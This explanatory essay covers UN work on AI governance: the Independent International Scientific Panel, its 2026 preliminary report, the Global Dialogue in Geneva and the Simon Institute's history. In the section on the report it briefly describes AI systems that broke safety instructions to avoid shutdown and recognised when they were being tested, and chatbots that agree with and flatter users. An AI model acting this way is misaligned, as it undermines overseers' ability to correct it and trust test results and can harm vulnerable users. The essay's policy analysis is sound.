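# Working on AI governance at the United Nations in Geneva, and the example of the Simon Institute

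## How the UN came to work on AI, and what its Scientific Panel does

Multilateral AI governance is the attempt by many states, under shared rules, to agree on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. The United Nations is its widest forum because all 193 member states have a seat there, whatever their size or technical strength. Some people who want AI to go well choose to work in or around the UN instead of joining a national government or an AI company. Whether that choice makes a difference depends partly on what the UN has set up for AI, which so far is mainly a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments.

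The negotiators are diplomats who work in permanent missions, which are in effect embassies to the UN. In a small state's mission, one person may cover AI along with half a dozen other subjects. Civil servants in the UN Secretariat prepare the meetings and papers, and the main office for AI is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The UN's specialised agencies have their own staff and budgets. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and telecoms standards, matters most here because it runs the yearly AI for Good summit. Think tanks, universities, companies and charities have no vote, but they supply research, briefings and occasionally wording that ends up in a negotiated text. One of these groups is the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank founded in 2021.

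The UN's work on AI is split between New York and Geneva. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, sits in New York, and diplomats there negotiated the UN's founding texts on AI. Geneva has the ITU, the UN's human rights office and the World Health Organization, and tends to get the more technical work. So someone who moves to Geneva to work on AI will often deal with what follows from the main political decisions rather than the decisions themselves. Mounting budget cuts and declining trust in multilateralism threaten Geneva's role as a hub, according to Digital Watch's *AI could be Geneva’s lifeline in times of crisis*.

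### From an advisory body to resolution 79/325

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a temporary group of experts, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, alongside academics and officials. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a dialogue open to every state in 2024. That September, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a larger declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact committed them to create both the panel and the dialogue but left most of the details for later.

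Settling the details took eleven months, and much of the argument was about independence. Developing countries wanted governments to keep a limited link to the Panel, with some say in its administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might pressure it. Nearly everyone wanted to keep large technology companies at a distance. Governments also distrusted the UN's own offices, which compete for mandates and donors, and were unwilling to hand the secretariat to ODET. ODET still became its coordinator, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel.

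The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, without a vote, on 26 August 2025. The resolution, whose title begins *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Each year the members must produce one summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research, and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the same resolution set up. They may also write shorter thematic briefs, and they update the Assembly up to twice a year. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can set out the evidence and the options but cannot tell governments which option to take. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue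 may cover military AI.

To address conflicts of interest, the resolution required every candidate to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must go on disclosing them. But it does not require anyone to publish or review those disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member must stand aside. The Assembly also encouraged states, companies and foundations to support the Panel through voluntary contributions, and it did want those made public. The resolution contains no rules of procedure, which Oweke attributes to governments' inability to agree on them. The arrangement is also not permanent, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, which is planned for 2027.

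### The members and the American objection

Applications were open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, although the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* stated that the work is unpaid. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men, from 37 countries. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

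The Assembly could have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026, 117 member states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

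Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), regretted the vote and asked for a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain's representative argued that AI creates an interdependence no state can govern alone. According to Euronews (2026), Guterres had argued that independent science would let every state take part on an equal footing, whatever its technical capacity.

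The Panel's mandate is a better answer to the charge of overreach. The Panel doesn't set or enforce rules, and it may not even recommend them. The United States had also let the resolution pass by consensus less than six months earlier. Still, the objection has some merit. Scientists who tell every government at once which risks are serious will influence what those governments regulate, even if they never propose a law, and a country that is home to most of the leading AI companies has reason to mind. The Panel also faces a considerable practical problem, because the government with the most power over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is on record against it.

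Some supporters of the Panel also had reservations. The United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures. Ukraine abstained because of Russia's nominee, citing the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The members had four months between their first meeting and their deadline. Bengio described the process to the General Assembly in June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members formed seven working groups, which covered AI science; applications in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and management and governance. Any member could read another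 group's drafts and sit in on its meetings. The whole Panel met weekly, and at a retreat in Madrid in April it set up a small editorial group to make urgent decisions. Ressa told journalists at the launch that the drafting took about a month and a half, according to the UN Transcripts record of that briefing.

The United Nations published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. The panel's members mainly warn that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. They cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) will follow instructions,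 and they describe laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes test results harder to trust.

The members also describe harms already under way: child sexual abuse material made with AI, persuasive falsehoods produced at scale, and chatbots' tendency to agree with users, which has been linked to severe mental health crises and some deaths. They cite specific benefits too, such as the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, which more than 3 million researchers use. They stress that a few firms and countries hold most of the capacity to build frontier models, while most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise even to assess them.

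The most useful idea for a policymaker is probably what the Panel calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time the evidence is solid it may be too late to act. The Panel has the same problem. Its figures stop in May 2026, and its next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*. Thematic briefs could fill part of the gap. The European Union has already suggested subjects for these briefs, including cybersecurity and the effects of AI on children.

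The members made no recommendations, though people kept asking for them. In June the Group of 77 asked whether the report would include concrete recommendations for developing countries. At the launch a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Another, from the news agency AFP, said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had also concentrated on explaining the science thirty years ago, and that it hadn't worked. According to the UN Transcripts, Bengio replied that facts are different from preferences and get distorted when the two mix. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. The Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and scientists remain free to argue for policies elsewhere, as he and Ressa do. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the value of the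 Panel's work depend heavily on what governments do about policy.

The text doesn't cover military uses of AI because the mandate excludes them. The members judged the evidence on the wider economy, jobs and the environment too thin for confident conclusions. The need for consensus also made the text more cautious. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because contested claims needed more evidence and negotiation to be included.

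Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that is easy to confuse with the Panel's. It grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it focuses on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. At a session on the 2026 edition, Bengio named the rise of autonomous agents as a main change since the 2025 edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The Panel has a broader remit, which includes benefits, languages, farming and children's rights. The General Assembly appoints the Panel's members, and their audience is every member state.

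The United Nations FAQ contrasts the Panel's continuing work with "one-off reports", but the Safety Report also recurs. The Panel probably added little new science on dangerous capabilities. Ressa told the Assembly that its members had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis. They produced a version that governments outside the small group of AI powers have more reason to regard as their own, which is of some use in a negotiation. However, the two documents do not independently confirm each other.

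### How independent the Panel is

States approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found it unclear whether the Panel's work would face similar filtering. According to the United Nations FAQ, the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The members also state that they had full discretion over the content.

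The Panel's independence from industry is harder to establish. It names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, point out that the Panel does not disclose the amounts or conditions of these donations, or publish declarations of its members' interests. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies one at Google DeepMind and another at Microsoft.

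The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable public database of its experts' declarations of interest, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish itemised declarations, create a similar committee with rules on when members must stand aside, pool its donations and separate its scientific work from ODET. Their article discloses that Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, and that the outlet, Tech Policy Press, has received money from Omidyar.

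There is a good case for industry researchers on the Panel, because much of the knowledge about frontier models is held by companies. When the resolution was still in draft, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group and setting up a separate industry advisory council. Four members out of forty are not a controlling share, and Tucker and colleagues themselves say that the missing declarations are not evidence of capture.

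None of that is a reason to keep the declarations private. In June the European Union asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest in practice. According to the UN Transcripts, Ressa replied that the membership is balanced and that members serve as individuals, draft collectively, keep dissent visible, and stay in touch with every region. These practices safeguard against one faction taking over, but they are not a procedure for handling conflicts of interest. Outsiders do not see much of the dissent either. They learn from the disclaimer only that members broadly agree and need not endorse every point. Members have to make these disclosures anyway, so publishing them would add little burden.

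On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. In the UN's defence, the resolution required members to disclose conflicts and never promised a Panel without them. AI philanthropy and AI investment also overlap a good deal, and a tie to a donor is weaker grounds for suspicion than a salary from an AI company. But an acknowledgement that follows a newspaper investigation is a poor substitute for a public register. The affair supports Tucker and colleagues' case more than any of the comparisons they drew in July.

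In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026), who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, worries about a different kind of dependence. His evidence is the Panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also left those words out, but kept the point that people design systems to operate with some autonomy. The Panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio connects this omission with Bengio's concern about existential risk and thinks it suits the industry. If chatbots simply "developed sycophancy", he argues, nobody at the company that trained them has to answer for it, and states with no AI researchers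 of their own may repeat the omission in their policies.

Salvaggio grants that elsewhere in the report the members name design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm. Bengio also told journalists at the launch that humans develop the technology under rules and incentives that society can change. There is also a reason to keep "human-defined objectives" out of a definition, since no developer asked for some of the behaviour that most worries the Panel. But developers are still responsible for what their training produces, intended or not, so the complaint partly holds as a criticism of the wording. "Companies trained chatbots in ways that made them flatter users" is at least as accurate as the Panel's wording, and it makes clear to legislators whose decisions to examine. The members could make that change in 2027 without altering any findings.

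By then the Panel will have lost its most prominent advocate, Guterres, who is stepping down after ten years. In November, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) called this a critical moment for global AI governance. The next Secretary-General inherits the current members, whose terms run to 11 February 2029. The secretariat is easier to change because the resolution leaves its organisation largely to the Secretary-General. Member states can also reopen the Panel's terms of reference at the 2027 review.

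## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and what UN talks can change

The Panel's members leave policy to governments, which are supposed to discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva. Resolution 79/325 limits the Dialogue to two days a year and requires it to meet alongside another UN event. Its purpose under the resolution is to let governments and others discuss cooperation and share what has worked, and participants have no power to adopt rules.

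The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developing country and one from a developed one. For 2026, Annalena Baerbock chose Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who head their countries' small missions in New York. With a secretariat from the Secretary-General's office, the ITU, ODET and UNESCO, they held six months of consultations and collected more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations (2026). They merged the resolution's seven topics into four themes: the opportunities and wider implications of AI, the divide between countries with and without AI capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

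Outside organisations could send submissions, hold side events, or offer a senior representative to co-chair a thematic discussion. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. One submission came from the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, academics and rights groups. CCG and GNI (2026) asked the co-chairs to connect the Dialogue with the many other AI forums and to find ways to finance AI capacity.

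*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. People who go to Geneva to work on severe risks from AI will probably meet many diplomats whose first concern is their own country's computing power, skills and institutions.

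Published attendance figures differ, partly because they count different things. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* reports that a co-chair gave a total of more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 member states at the closing ceremony. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gives the same number for people taking part, from more than 170 countries, in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and 163 country delegations, with over 60 ministers. The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* reports that Tammsaar spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries the day after the meeting, but it is unclear what that number covers. The 3,000 figure is probably the best estimate of attendance, since the 4,200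 figure counts registrations.

Before the meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) warned against two days of scripted national statements, but much of the meeting consisted of them. On the first morning, the Panel had an hour to present its report, governments had two hours for statements, and other participants had one, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Government statements ran over into the second afternoon. Russia's deputy minister for digital development presented two Russian language models and offered to share the country's experience. Some states that wanted to speak could not, and Tammsaar later acknowledged the criticism.

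### What the co-chairs wrote down

On the first day, an AFP reporter asked whether the meeting would produce a joint statement or anything else concrete. According to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, López named two things. The first was the summary required by the resolution, in which the co-chairs, two ambassadors, record what they heard. The second was the AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and organisations list projects they already run. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the summary has less political weight because governments do not negotiate it.

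They heard "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so closing them needs sustained investment.
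- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Hardly any government would object to these four points. Safety was one of the four themes but has no point of its own, and the list contains nothing about testing models before release or keeping control of autonomous systems. The Panel's members had just told the same audience that both were urgent. Five coalitions of civil society groups had also asked the co-chairs to name uses of AI that call for a ban or a moratorium, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The four points contain none of their examples, which included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, and systems that make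 chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse.

Several ideas raised over the two days are still proposals. Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge and for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also said he would soon send the General Assembly a recommendation for a global fund on AI. Baerbock expected the fund to exist by the next Dialogue but could not say how much money it would hold. Costa Rica suggested that countries reach "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. This would mean shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

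No state or company took on a legal obligation in Geneva. Neither the four points nor a listing on the Partnership Hub is legally binding.

### Why the main decisions may happen elsewhere

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Tanner and colleagues take these figures from the Panel's report. The machines' location is a reasonable proxy for who can train frontier models, but the figures leave out smaller facilities and don't show who rents the machines. If the other 191 member states agreed on a rule for training such models and applied it on their own territory, it would cover about a tenth of that capacity.

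The American government has rejected a UN role in AI governance from the start. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, did so at the UN debate that launched the Dialogue in September 2025 (Axios, 2025). The United States was the only country to push back there, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Five months later, in India, Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and argued that AI governance has to be local because it must serve the needs of particular people (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

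The United States did take part in the July meeting, however. Tanner and colleagues report that an adviser from Kratsios's office spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth, although Aneja and Gupta write of the country's "absence". China's ambassador in Geneva also spoke, about the AI divide.

Both powers are also building their own groups. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June summit. New signatories included El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue less than two weeks later. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. At a private Brookings discussion with experts that month, several participants questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, and speakers considered the Chinese organisation more for show than substance. Neither group is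 obviously stronger than the UN, but small states are clearly hedging.

The two countries also talk directly. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The main result came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States announced a new bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary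 said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks.

I think the bilateral route has the better claim to be where the most dangerous questions get settled.

The United States and China are the two governments that would have to restrain themselves, and the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, so their understanding on nuclear weapons could not have come from it. But their bilateral talks have also produced little, more often spoken assurances than written texts, and the other 191 states have no seat in them. At the Dialogue, a Romanian official welcomed the bilateral talks and hoped they would deepen. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on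 specific issues. If they are right, the UN can spread and build on an agreement between the two countries but can't substitute for one.

Baerbock told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said much the same about binding global rules in the current political climate. Aneja and Gupta add that researchers and affected communities had documented many of the harms under discussion long before July. More discussion of those harms has little value unless somebody acts on it.

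In PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, argues that the UN deals only with the demand side of AI, meaning how people use it and how it affects them. He says the UN has no presence on the supply side, where companies build, test and release frontier models. Britain and the United States test such models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. He cites as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors work inside nuclear facilities. As a first step, he proposes a small UN evaluation unit that the companies would invite in on the same voluntary terms.

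The diagnosis is largely correct. The Dialogue has safety on its agenda, but nobody at the UN can examine a model before its release. But the nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. The IAEA grew out of a proposal that US President Dwight Eisenhower made to the General Assembly in 1953, and today's American government doesn't want a similar agency for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors voluntarily. An AI agency with the same rules would have the strongest inspection rights in the countries that matter least.

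The small unit is more realistic because it needs only the companies' consent to begin. But in Accascina's own example, the American government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline, then let about a hundred American institutions have it two weeks later. A government with that power could probably also stop a company from showing a model to UN staff, even if the company had agreed to do so.

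### What smaller states get from it

For many countries, the UN is the only forum on AI governance where they have a seat by right. The G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe have produced AI frameworks, but for small groups of states. Tammsaar recalled Guterres saying that, not long ago, more than 100 countries had no involvement in AI affairs. The Group of 77 (2026) called the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum for cooperation on AI. It also proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. Two days of meetings could not achieve that, and high attendance is not evidence that later meetings will.

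The UN could at least coordinate its own AI work better without asking the United States or China. On the second afternoon, officials presented an online catalogue of that work. It included 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, and only 87 of them involved more than one body. A ministry with two people working on AI would benefit from fewer, better-coordinated offers of help.

The first session supports the claim that every state can have a seat much better than the claim that every state has a voice. Delegations from 163 countries attended, a wide turnout for a first meeting, but some never got to speak. López acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers. At a workshop the next day, some participants described the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue" and asked how the organisers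 had used their contributions. Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, credit the co-chairs for inclusiveness and attention to human rights, but still found "a glaring lack of clarity" about what the Dialogue is for.

Shared evidence did visibly change the conversation. Participants in the Brookings discussion said the Panel's report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. More than one saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the meeting abstract. Governments also emphasized the parts of the report that suited them. The Group of 77 said the report confirmed many of the concerns developing countries had raised, and focused on the concentration of computing power and expertise. That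 reading is accurate, but it leaves out most of what the Panel wrote about losing control of AI systems.

The argument with the most practical promise is that small coalitions can form at such meetings and act without waiting for everyone else. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that some groups of countries could pool computing power and others could agree on common standards for problems such as deepfakes. It concedes that these coalitions cannot bind the United States or China. They could still spare a country from choosing between incompatible American, Chinese and European rules.

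Countries that build no frontier models also have some leverage as customers. Baerbock gave the example of India's response to Grok, an AI app that could turn photographs of women and girls into undressed images. She told reporters that the company soon disabled the feature because it wanted to stay in the market. India could act alone because its market is enormous. A small country would need partners, and a meeting of 163 delegations is a good place to look for them.

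At a side event, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy extended this idea to a possible global compact on extreme AI risks. A study discussed there, described in Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), compared policies in eight places, including the United States, China, the EU and India. It found overlapping interest in testing models before release, protecting their weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and reporting incidents. Speakers pointed to the treaty banning landmines, which small and medium-sized states achieved together with campaigners. The treaty is an encouraging precedent for the method, but less so for the reach of a compact, because states that could give up their own landmines cannot give up frontier models that belong to others.

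The clearest example of a coalition that week formed outside the Dialogue, at the ITU's AI for Good summit, which opened on 7 July. Stokel-Walker reports that the ITU launched a group on verifying the identity of AI agents, backed by Huawei, China Mobile, Thales and the French and Korean governments. Such standards are voluntary, but companies follow them to gain credibility and access to markets. Chinese institutions are leading much of the work, including an effort to build common tests for AI models. Whoever writes those tests will influence what buyers around the world regard as safe. Someone with technical skills may have more influence in these standards workshops than in the plenary hall.

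### New York and Geneva in 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs have a harder task because the resolution requires them to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. Governments will have to negotiate that text, so it should carry more weight than the 2026 summary, although it still won't be binding. It will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, which the resolution assigns to the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues place the review in May.

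Much of this bargaining will probably take place in New York, where the delegations to the General Assembly work. But Geneva will host the next meeting of the separate AI summit series in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The series began at Bletchley Park and went on to Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026. An adviser from the Swiss foreign ministry has described preparations that include researchers, companies and civil society from the start. Outside groups are already planning for the summit. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI intends to publish its first full report on AI safety risks in poorer regions in time for it, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

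The resolution provides for a Dialogue every year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and not for only one more meeting, as some participants in the Brookings discussion believed. But it lets the Assembly reconsider the arrangement at the 2027 review. A new Secretary-General cannot abolish the Dialogue, as Chatham House notes, but could give it a lower priority. If the Assembly keeps it going, it is due back in Geneva in 2028.

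## The Simon Institute: its strategy, its work and its record

Diplomats in small missions need someone to explain what a technical finding means and what a draft text would commit their country to, and the Simon Institute tries to do that. Its founders published their reasoning in unusual detail when they started, so outsiders can compare the plan with what happened.

### The plan of 2021

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer met in 2014 while studying international relations. A year later they founded a Geneva group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. They announced the institute on the movement's online forum in March 2021, in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021). They started from longtermism, roughly the view that future generations deserve much more weight in today's decisions.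 They argued that humanity can flourish in the long run only if it survives global catastrophic risks, which are risks of serious harm worldwide. They saw policymaking as the most influential way for people to coordinate deliberately, and chose to work on how policymakers make decisions, hoping that better decisions would later lead to better institutions and agendas.

The founders gave four reasons for working internationally. Preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war benefits every country and needs many of them to cooperate. Other longtermist policy groups worked mostly on the United States and Britain, so the UN was neglected. The founders also thought that worries about national security heavily constrained work inside national governments. Finally, because almost every government has a mission in Geneva, they expected that what happened there "ripples back to national governments". Their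 case depends heavily on that last claim, but they gave no example of it.

The founders chose Geneva for more practical reasons. The UN agencies and the missions are close together, and local foundations hold about $17 billion that outsiders can hardly access. The founders had also lived in Geneva since 2014 and knew people there.

They began with training, including a tabletop exercise on pandemics for diplomats working on the Biological Weapons Convention. They thought that agreement on policy emerges gradually as people talk, so a newcomer first has to earn trust and find out what officials lack. They did not plan to make policy recommendations in the foreseeable future. Public attention could easily backfire on an organisation too small to handle it, and Seifert thought that longtermists did not yet have fully worked-out policies to offer.

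The institute's name fits this plan, because Herbert Simon (1916–2001) formalised bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited mental capacity. Simon was a political scientist, psychologist, economist and computer scientist who won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize. A diplomat may neglect an unlikely catastrophe because they have too much else to read, and training could help with that.

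### Insiders and campaigners

Michael Aird, who had commented on a draft of Stauffer and Seifert's post, questioned the strategy in a reply below it. He leaned towards their approach, but thought they had skipped an option between campaigning in public and quietly building capacity, which was to take specific recommendations to a few key officials in private. Seifert agreed and said the institute would do some of this, although its message would stay general for now.

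They differed more on where political opportunities come from. Aird guessed that public campaigns had opened the way for government action on climate change and civil rights. Seifert replied that "public advocacy doesn't create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation". He argued that politicians under pressure will do whatever looks best at that moment, so pressure only helps once somebody has a good proposal ready. He preferred an insider strategy of becoming a trusted participant in policy circles. He cited research, mostly on the United States, in which the success of advocacy campaigns correlated with advocates' connections and knowledge of institutions, but not with campaign budgets.

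That evidence is fairly weak, because people who win policy fights also gain connections in the process. Seifert's point about timing is better, but a well-designed proposal can also be ignored for years if no government feels pressure to adopt it. The landmine treaty needed both friendly states and campaigners. Seifert also said that international civil servants have no voters to mobilise. Aird replied that UN delegates work for governments that have voters.

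Aird also raised the argument that important opportunities might close soon, so it could be worth rushing even at a higher risk of backfiring, though he did not believe this himself. Seifert thought being too alarmist would quickly use up the little credibility the institute had, but he conceded that if you only have one chance, you might as well try public advocacy.

In 2021 Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a plan for reforming international cooperation that referred to "existential" risks, meaning risks of human extinction or irreversible collapse. According to the Simon Institute's review of its first year, the philosopher Toby Ord and staff from two research groups had helped to introduce the concept through personal contacts in Guterres's office. This account comes from an ally, but if it is right, a few well-placed people changed the language of a major UN report, which is much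 easier than changing what governments do.

### The move to frontier AI

In April 2022 the founders still preferred to work on risk in general. They thought this suited UN discussions better than a focus on AI or engineered pathogens and made the institute look less partisan. They also still made no recommendations of their own and offered policy ideas only jointly with subject experts.

Both policies soon changed. The institute held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with diplomats, academics, companies and civil society. These led to a focus on AI in the Global Digital Compact, according to its *GDC submission*, which recommended, among other things, common safety standards that countries with different values and laws could all use. In 2023 the institute narrowed its work to AI. When negotiators released the Compact's first draft in 2024, its staff wrote a seven-page response,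 which *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (Schmidt, 2024) recommended to other readers. In 2025 the staff advised on the design of the Panel and the Dialogue.

The founders' caution made sense in 2021, when they had few contacts and no settled proposals. Once governments were negotiating a text, an adviser with no opinion on its wording would have been of little use.

Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* has the fullest public list of the institute's current activities, and reads like the institute's own description. Staff have run a three-part briefing series for missions in Geneva and courses for missions in New York, in English and French. They demonstrate AI systems live and have held workshops to support diplomats negotiating the Panel and the Dialogue. They also advise individual policymakers privately.

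The institute now calls its work "frontier AI diplomacy". In a job advertisement from around January 2026, it said it builds bridges between governments, companies and the UN system and does much of the work "behind closed doors". The advertisement also said that Herbert Simon had led exchanges between Western and Chinese researchers. The GenAI Collective's *Behind the Scenes of Global AI Diplomacy*, an invitation to a happy hour in Washington, credited the institute with facilitating direct discussions with China but did not name the participants or the subjects.

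Some of Stauffer's connections are easier to confirm. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, lists him among its 30 authors, along with Bengio and researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. So serious people in the field are willing to publish with him, although such a long author list reveals little about what each person contributed.

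### One project from start to result

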